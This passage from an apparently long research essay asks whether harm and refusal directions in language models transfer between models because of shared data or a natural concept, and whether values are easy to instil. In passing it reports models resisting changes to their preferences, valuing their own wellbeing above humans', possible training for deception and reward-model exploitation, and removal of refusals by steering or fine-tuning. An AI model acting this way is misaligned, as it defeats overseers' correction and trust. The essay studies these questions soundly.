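That mechanism may have come from another chat model. Both models were trained after ChatGPT's release, when its replies had begun to appear on the web, and many of their refusals sounded like a chat model's. Readers of the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. They added that the developers of the next Qwen generation, Qwen2, had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to theirs.

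LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful instructions, so models can learn to refuse without ChatGPT's replies. But its refusals were short and blunt, and ablating the refusal direction did not stop them. When steered with its own direction, it often claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. Pythia 12B, another base model trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests.

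The post counted refusals by their opening phrases, such as "I cannot". People often write these phrases online when they don't know how to help, so some of LLaMA 1's refusals may have had little to do with harm. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, which could explain part of the difference.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives further evidence that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining. Researchers fine-tuned base models on responses alone, without the instructions that had prompted them, and the models could still recognise and reject unsafe requests. Since the fine-tuning never paired a harmful request with a refusal, the models probably connected the two using what they had learned in pretraining. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which directions from late in pretraining already had a modest effect on the final model's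 refusals.

### Experiments that change the data

Maini and colleagues rated web pages for safety and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They then gave all the models the same kind of post-training, which included examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Finally, they trained the models further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests after this training.

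| Pretraining text | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| As above, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| As above, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. The difference is only five percentage points, though, and Chang and colleagues found that compliance also varies between pretraining runs that differ only in random seed. The gains from the added text are larger and better supported.

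Maini and colleagues also inserted a special marker throughout passages rated unsafe, to make the model's representations of safe and unsafe text more distinct. They combined this with a method of generating text that avoids continuations likely to contain the marker, and the rate of harmful answers fell to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only in post-training, the rate was about 30%. This suggests that the marker works better when the model learns it early, but these rates measure the model's behaviour, not its activations.

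Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, measured the internal separation directly. They kept the model size and the kinds of safety text the same, but introduced that text at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Until that point, the models saw only safe text. They then trained linear probes to distinguish web passages that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe.

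Introducing safety text earlier in training made the two kinds of passage easier to separate in the final layer. The improvement was slight without the marker and larger with it, and separation was clearest when the marker was used from the start. So the training data affects how distinctly a model represents harm. Starting earlier also gave the model more safety text in total, which may explain part of the effect.

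The models with the clearest separation were not always the safest, which is another case where a model's response to harm does not match its representation of harm. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those given safety text starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe text. Including safety text from the beginning was best only with the method that uses the marker to avoid harmful continuations.

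The probe's labels came from the rating scheme that Maini and colleagues used to build their safety data. Training with the marker therefore teaches a model to distinguish safe from unsafe data as the scheme does, and the probe partly measures how well the model learned that distinction. If two laboratories rated their data with the same classifier, that alone could make their models' harm directions more alike.

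Neither study transferred a direction between its models. A natural next step is to use ordinary text to fit a map between a model trained on unfiltered web pages and one trained only on safe pages. If the harm direction transferred well, the second model must have learned to distinguish harmful from harmless text without explicit examples of harmful text.

Experiments on other concepts show how training data can affect the similarity between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) altered the training text of 300-million-parameter models and examined how they represented numbers. All the models developed the same periodic patterns, repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, even when the altered text no longer showed which numbers occur together. A finer geometric similarity appeared only when the text kept certain kinds of structure. Some of the similarity between models' harm directions could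 likewise come from little more than word frequencies.

In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to the training text changed how models represented English concepts more than changing the random seed did. The study had only one run per added language, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Harm directions also depend on data within multilingual models, where Ivanova and Balani and Panda found weak transfer involving languages with little training text.

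### Models trained on separate corpora

If shared documents fully explained the transfer, models with no documents in common should not have similar representations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using models that were each trained on a single language. Their main comparison used nine small models with the same architecture, each trained on about a gigabyte of text. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other languages.

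They ran translated sentences through each pair of models and compared the activations using CKA, the global similarity measure discussed earlier. The average score was 0.78, and it fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that translations no longer matched. Similarity increased with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups, with different architectures, scored 0.71 on average and 0.18 after shuffling.

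Zhou and colleagues then fitted a rotation between each pair of small models on a few thousand translated sentences. On new sentences, the rotated activation was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time. Without the rotation, this happened 0.2% of the time.

As a causal test, Zhou and colleagues gave the German model an unfinished sentence about one country's capital and replaced its activation for that country with the English model's rotated activation for another. For example, if the sentence was about France and the new activation was for Japan, Tokyo should have become more likely. The new country's capital became more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own activation for the new country and about 50%, the rate expected by chance, when they used random activations. They had not refitted the rotation for this task, so the success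 is unlikely to be an artefact of the fitting.

They describe the result as flipping the German model's prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the new capital's probability, even if the model's first choice stays the same. With French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese included, the success rate ranged from 66% to 85%.

Separate corpora can still contain much of the same information. German and English websites carry translations of the same news reports, manuals and encyclopedia articles, and a check for English words would not find them. Part of the similarity between the models also seems to come from similarity between the languages. The English-German pair scored 0.82 and the Chinese-Arabic pair 0.64, and distance in grammar was the best predictor of the score. Still, the models shared no documents apart from any translations, so representations can align without training on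 the same pages.

### Political refusals

Developers disagree more about refusing politically sensitive questions than about refusing harmful requests, which makes the two a useful contrast. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, note that moderation of political topics varies between organisations and jurisdictions. They studied a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that often avoided questions about Chinese politics. Steering removed this avoidance almost entirely, while the model continued to refuse harmful requests.

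The two kinds of refusal must therefore depend on at least partly different directions in this model, perhaps partly because they are different behaviours. García-Ferrero and colleagues also counted evasive and government-aligned answers as political refusals, while refusals of harmful requests are usually more direct.

Overlapping web text alone can't easily explain why models differ in their political refusals. Models from many companies were trained on text about Chinese politics, and Frank's probes detected politically sensitive topics in all eight models tested. Whether a model answers depends more on its developer's policy. By the same reasoning, Llama and Qwen may share a refusal direction for bomb-making largely because Meta and Alibaba both decided their models should refuse such requests.

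Researchers could test this with a map fitted on ordinary text. They would use it to transfer Qwen's refusal direction to Llama, then score the same prompts along that direction in both models. Questions about Chinese politics should score high in Qwen and low in Llama, while requests for bomb-making instructions should score high in both. That result would place the difference between the models in the refusal step. It would not explain why developers agree that models should refuse bomb-making requests, which may be because nearly everyone recognises the harm.

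### How much a successful transfer should change our view

Suppose that there are two hypotheses. Under the "natural concept" hypothesis, most capable learners would arrive at much the same concept of harm. Under the "shared data" hypothesis, models represent harm similarly only because they learned from much the same text. Both make transfer between today's models likely. With invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the likelihood ratio is

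$$\frac{P(\text{transfer} \mid \text{natural concept})}{P(\text{transfer} \mid \text{shared data})} = \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 1.125$$

For someone who started at 50%, one success would raise the probability of a natural concept to only 53%. Ten independent successes would raise it to 76%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.125 and ten multiply them by about 3.2. But successes between models trained on the same web pages are not independent. If the shared text caused one success, it probably caused the others too, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

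An experiment on models with separate training data could tell us far more. If the probability of transfer were 0.7 under the natural-concept explanation and 0.2 under the shared-data explanation, the likelihood ratio for a success would be 3.5. Starting from 50%, a single success would raise the probability of the natural-concept explanation to 78%, and a single failure would lower it to 27%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why one well-designed test could tell us more than many further transfers between Llama and Qwen.

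### A two-by-two design

The ideal experiment would vary both the training data and the architecture. The table gives each hypothesis's prediction and the closest existing evidence.

| Training data | Architecture | Natural concept predicts | Shared data predicts | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Transfer | Transfer | Refusal directions between two sizes of Gemma 2 |
| Same | Different | Transfer | Transfer | Refusal directions from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, whose data may overlap only in part |
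| Disjoint | Same | Transfer | Little or no transfer | Facts carried between one-language models, but not harm |
| Disjoint | Different | Transfer | Little or no transfer | Similar representations of sentences, but no test of harm |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the training data are disjoint. The other comparisons are still needed to check the method. If a direction failed to transfer between two models with the same data and architecture, the map between them would probably be faulty, and a failure with disjoint data would then be weak evidence that transfer depends on shared data. If transfer succeeded only between models with the same architecture, the similarity might come from the network's design instead of from the data or the world.

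For models with the same data and architecture, there is also evidence from other concepts. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but poorly for identifying programming languages and human languages. Strictly speaking, there is no evidence for models with the same data but different architectures, because Bosco and Srinivasan used existing models and could not control their training data.

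Researchers could use the models from Zhou and colleagues to study harm with disjoint data. They could fit a rotation on ordinary translated sentences, leaving out harmful topics, and ask native speakers to write harmful and harmless prompts separately in each language. They could then compare transfer for harm with transfer for matched concepts unrelated to values. The larger models would be a better choice because the smallest may not represent harm well enough.

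Refusal would be harder to test, because each model would also need its own safety training. Different people would have to write the safety examples for each language, without help from a common chat model. Otherwise, the models would share post-training data even though their pretraining data was separate.

### Human text and the world

The calculation above assumes the two hypotheses compete, but a natural concept would also affect the training data. People write that poison kills because it does, so two corpora with no documents in common will both describe poisonings, injuries and thefts. Models trained on them may learn similar things because both corpora describe the same world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that shared data and shared world structure are hard to separate, and leaves the problem open.

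This reply is strongest for facts. English and German texts agree that Paris is the capital of France because they describe the same country, and that agreement was enough for Zhou and colleagues to transfer facts between models. The reply also works for the physical aspects of harm, such as which substances are toxic and what happens to people who swallow them.

It is weaker for the judgement that someone should not help with a poisoning. Texts are consistent on this because the people who write them mostly agree, and a model could learn that agreement without learning anything about poison beyond what people say about it. Human judgements also affect which texts are used for training. Sam and colleagues note that most developers use simple filters to remove some harmful content from pretraining data, for example by blocking certain websites or explicit profanity. Models trained on similarly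 filtered text may reflect the filters' criteria for what is harmful.

The reply does not explain conventions of refusal. Nothing about poison requires a chatbot to apologise before declining, or to avoid questions about a particular government. If two models share these behaviours, copied text and similar company policies explain them much better than the structure of the world does.

Researchers could test how much the judgements matter by removing them from the training text, much as *Convergent Evolution* removed different kinds of structure from text about numbers. They could train one model on text that describes injuries and their causes but never condemns them, and another on text that condemns harmful acts but leaves out their consequences. If an ordinary model's harm direction transferred well to the first model but poorly to the second, that would suggest the direction comes mainly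 from descriptions of the world. The opposite result would suggest that models mainly learn what people disapprove of.

The rewriting method of Maini and colleagues shows that such changes are possible at scale. But if Llama rewrote both corpora, the two models would again share a source, and Llama's own judgements about harm could influence what it kept or removed. Human editors would avoid this problem but could prepare enough text only for much smaller models.

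## Does the transfer show that human values are easy for a model to acquire?

Transfer between languages and models shows that a model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests is often easy to locate with a few labelled examples, but not that human values are easy for a model to acquire. Harm is only part of what people value, and getting a model to act on that distinction in situations its developers did not train it for is a separate problem.

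The optimistic argument has five steps:

1. Harm directions found in one language or model work in others.
2. Models therefore converge on a shared concept of harm.
3. The concept is therefore natural, meaning that most capable learners would arrive at it.
4. A natural concept takes little data to learn.
5. Developers can therefore readily train a model to act on it.

The essays *Alignment By Default* (John Wentworth, LessWrong, 2020) and *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Beren Millidge, 2024) give independent reasons for some of the later steps.

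### From transfer to a natural concept

Transfer is well supported for languages in which models reliably refuse and for most of the model families that researchers have compared. But the models could share only a coarse distinction between dangerous and ordinary requests, or a sensitivity to the same alarming words. The best evidence against this is that the probe Bosco and Srinivasan transferred from Llama to Falcon-Mamba recognised kinds of harm that they had not used to fit it. This suggests that the models share a fairly broad distinction, at least in English and for the harms that appear in safety datasets.

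It is harder to show that the shared concept is natural, because shared training text could also produce it. An older objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays influenced much of the early work on AI alignment. He argued in *Thou Art Godshatter* and *Value is Fragile* that human values are many separate drives left by evolution, and that no simple principle generates them. If so, it is unclear why a very different kind of learner would acquire the same ones.

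Wentworth replies in *Alignment By Default* that trees are also messy products of evolution, yet many neural networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. A concept can describe something complicated and still be a natural summary of it. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

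Wentworth later wrote that this estimate had covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He treated the naturalness of values themselves as a separate question, so the increase is less encouraging about values than it looks. Pain, death and friendship could all be natural concepts even if there were no natural rule for weighing them against one another. A harm direction may mostly track individual concepts of this kind, such as injuries and weapons.

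### Locating a concept with few labels

Wentworth thinks pointing to values is harder than learning them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody would know how to pick them out. If a model has a simple representation of values, a few examples might be enough to find it.

Transfer experiments support this for harm, since Bosco and Srinivasan built useful detectors for a new model with at most 64 labelled prompts. But so few labels are enough only because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the experiments do not measure how much text a model needs before it represents harm.

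Some arithmetic shows what a few labels can and can't settle. Suppose a model has 65,536 candidate features, one of which is harm, and each labelled prompt rules out half of the remaining candidates. Sixteen labels are then enough to find the right one. Now suppose that two of the features are "harmful" and "what raters call harmful", and that they agree on 99% of prompts. The chance that 64 random prompts include no case where they differ is

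$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

More labels would not solve this problem, because the labels come from the raters. A rater might approve a request to mix two cleaning products without knowing that the mixture produces toxic gas. If the training data contains enough mistakes like this, a feature that tracks the raters' judgement will fit the data better than one that tracks harm.

Wentworth hopes that training data might be accurate enough to point a model towards its existing representation of human values, but noisy enough that the model couldn't do better by learning how the raters produce their labels. He warns that this middle range may not exist.

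Millidge claims more broadly that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He was responding to a common view on LessWrong that an AI system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment with human aims. His most relevant evidence comes from reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training. A reward model is often a small network or a single linear layer attached to a language model. Millidge infers that language models already represent much of what it takes to judge a reply, which makes sense because people often write about their values. He also points out that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want well before they are good at getting it.

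A linear layer that gives one score is a direction, so this evidence is similar to the evidence from harm probes and has similar limits. Reward models can also fail on unfamiliar material. In tests covering 69 kinds of shift between training and test data, reward models favoured replies that sounded like internet text and did not learn by default to judge how well replies followed instructions. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed.

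Millidge concedes in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that a reward model may have weak points, which a chat model could exploit if it were trained to maximise the reward model's score. He also leaves open which values to choose, and says he does not fully understand how to instil them. His essay is therefore a better argument for models understanding human values than for models adopting them.

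### Harm is only part of what people value

Even a perfect harm direction would not cover most of what people value. In transfer experiments, "harmful" usually means that a dataset's creators expected a chat model to refuse the request. Human values also include consent, which separates surgery from assault, fairness, which can matter when a family divides an inheritance and none of the options is dangerous, and goods such as friendship and play. A model trained only to avoid harmful answers could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

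The same problem affects Millidge's suggestion that a system can handle uncertainty by treating doubtful outcomes as bad. Refusing when unsure is sensible if a request might help someone build a weapon, but a model that always did so would also turn away people who needed urgent medical advice.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are significantly different targets for AI alignment. A refusal direction reflects a developer's policy, which need not match any of these. Such directions can also control a behaviour without explaining a model's full conception of an idea like "evil". Qureshi, describing work by the researcher Owain Evans on directions for traits such as maliciousness, compares them to a dial that turns a behaviour up or down.

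The best reply is that harm is not the only value concept that transfers. Xu and colleagues found directions for fairness, truthfulness and several moral theories in many languages, and Bello and colleagues reported transferring some attitudes between two sizes of Gemma. But recognising several values does not settle how to weigh them. Suppose two people both give option A 3 points for fairness and 2 for harm, and give option B 1 point for each. If they subtract harm from fairness multiplied by a weight w, A is better when

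$$3w - 2 > w - 1$$

which means that w must be above 0.5. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still choose differently.

Everyday advice often depends on how much weight to give competing values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) examines the values that language models favour in ordinary dilemmas, and warns that if their advice increasingly favours autonomy and opportunity over care and connection, it could gradually change how people make decisions. Neither side is harmful in itself, so a harm direction would be little help in choosing between them.

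Yudkowsky raises a further problem in *Value is Fragile*, where he argues that leaving out a single component of human values could ruin the result. His example is boredom. A powerful system with every human value except the desire for novelty might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent experience.

How much it matters that a model's concept of harm is rough depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. A chat model judging one request at a time can do fairly well with a rough concept because many cases are clear. A system that searched through millions of plans for the highest score would be more likely to find one that scores well but conflicts with people's values. Transfer experiments mostly resemble the chat model's task.

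### Convergence on preferences that nobody chose

Language models also converge on preferences about trade-offs, and some of these preferences are undesirable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences in 23 models. They wrote a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because models without a clear preference often pick the same answer letter regardless of which outcome it stands for.

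They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y then depends on the gap between the two means, scaled by their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The standard normal curve turns the scaled gap d into a probability, so a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had held out, compared with 50.3% for random answers. In larger models, linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations.

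More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is a driving factor.

Some trends are reassuring. For example, more capable models gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power. But GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. More capable models also tended to be less willing to accept changes to their preferences, with a correlation of −0.64 between this willingness and scores on a general knowledge test.

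Convergence therefore doesn't guarantee good values. If models agree because they learned from similar text, they may share the biases in that text as well as its sensible judgements. A harm direction that transfers well may also reflect those biases.

Part of the apparent convergence could come from measurement noise. Small models give noisier answers, so their measured utilities look less alike even if their underlying preferences are as similar as those of large models. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' preferences is 0.8. If real preferences account for only 30% of the variation in each of two small models' measured utilities, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. If they account for 90% in each of two large models, it will be 0.72. All the models also had assistant training, so the comparison can't show how much of the similarity came from pretraining.

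The exchange rates between lives can also exaggerate fairly weak preferences. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b. If two nationalities have the same a, the number of lives of the second that equal one life of the first is

$$N = e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$$

If a is 0.2 and the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.46 (both invented values), N is about 10. But if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose one life of the first nationality over one of the second only 68% of the time. So a tenfold exchange rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model nearly always favours one group.

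The rates also depend on the wording of the question. A critic reworded it, repeated the test with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. In reply, Mazeika agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. However, Mazeika and colleagues report in their paper that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages and several phrasings. The overall ranking of outcomes may therefore be more stable than the exchange rates.

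### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A system can know what people value without sharing those values. A fraudster has to understand what victims care about to exploit them. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes how hard it is to state a wish that captures everything the wisher cares about. He later added a note rejecting the interpretation that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. His position concerns getting the right goal into a system, so an accurate harm probe is not evidence against it.

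Changing a chat model's representations of harm can change whether it refuses, which suggests that it acts on them. But training can break this link. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept requests that the models still represented as harmful. A trained refusal is also narrower than a motive, which would influence the model's behaviour in many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considered this step the least likely to succeed. Even if a model has a simple representation of human values, he gave only a 10–20% chance that training would align the model with them. Combined with his 70% chance that the model has such a representation, that makes 7–14%. He put the overall chance at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was deception, meaning that training would select for systems that look as if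 they are doing what people want.

One reader objected that a good representation of values could make deception more likely. A model that already knew what its trainers wanted could use this knowledge to get high ratings while pursuing another goal. Wentworth's 10–20% was conditional on a good representation, so he might regard this objection as a reason for the low number.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences that language models express also motivate them. They first asked seven chat models to choose between outcomes in four areas, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. Rankings fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and included some of the same kinds of bias that Mazeika and colleagues had found.

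They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompts described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then compared the texts without knowing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, shown in the table. A result of 50% means the change had no overall effect on quality.

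| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Changed version judged better | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try as hard as possible | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

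The models wrote better when told to try harder, so the test could detect a difference in quality. Offering them outcomes they ranked highly had little or no effect on quality. Their stated preferences about nationalities or policies may therefore be less dangerous than they appear. For the same reason, good stated preferences are weak evidence of good motives.

Unlike in the main comparison, models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before the comparison. A preference may affect behaviour mainly where training has linked the two. However, the harmful outcomes were also more extreme. In the main comparison, both outcomes were often good, such as saving the lives of one group or another, so the models may have had less reason to treat them differently.

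Other evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions about their preferences with their choices in strategic games, and found that the answers put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than the choices did. A model's values can evidently affect its behaviour, but asking it to choose between outcomes does not reliably predict how.

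Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions to match the assembly's choices. Agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that stated preferences are fairly easy to change, but the test was not very demanding because it mostly covered new pairings of familiar outcomes. The questions drew on only 373 outcomes, and each appeared in about 55 training questions on average.

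It is less clear that the new preferences guided the model's behaviour. On open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. These questions still asked the model to state a choice, so they are a weaker test of motivation than the writing tasks.

A better test of whether values are easy to instil would count the training examples needed to change a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Researchers could train one copy of a model to favour outcomes that reduce harm, and another to favour outcomes that fit an arbitrary rule, such as taking place near the sea. At several points in training, after both copies had seen the same number of examples, they would measure how much effort each put into unfamiliar tasks that led to its favoured outcomes. If the harm-reduction copy's effort changed after far fewer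 examples, that would be evidence that harm reduction is unusually easy to instil as a motive. Both copies would have to start from a base model, because a chat model has already had extensive training on harm.
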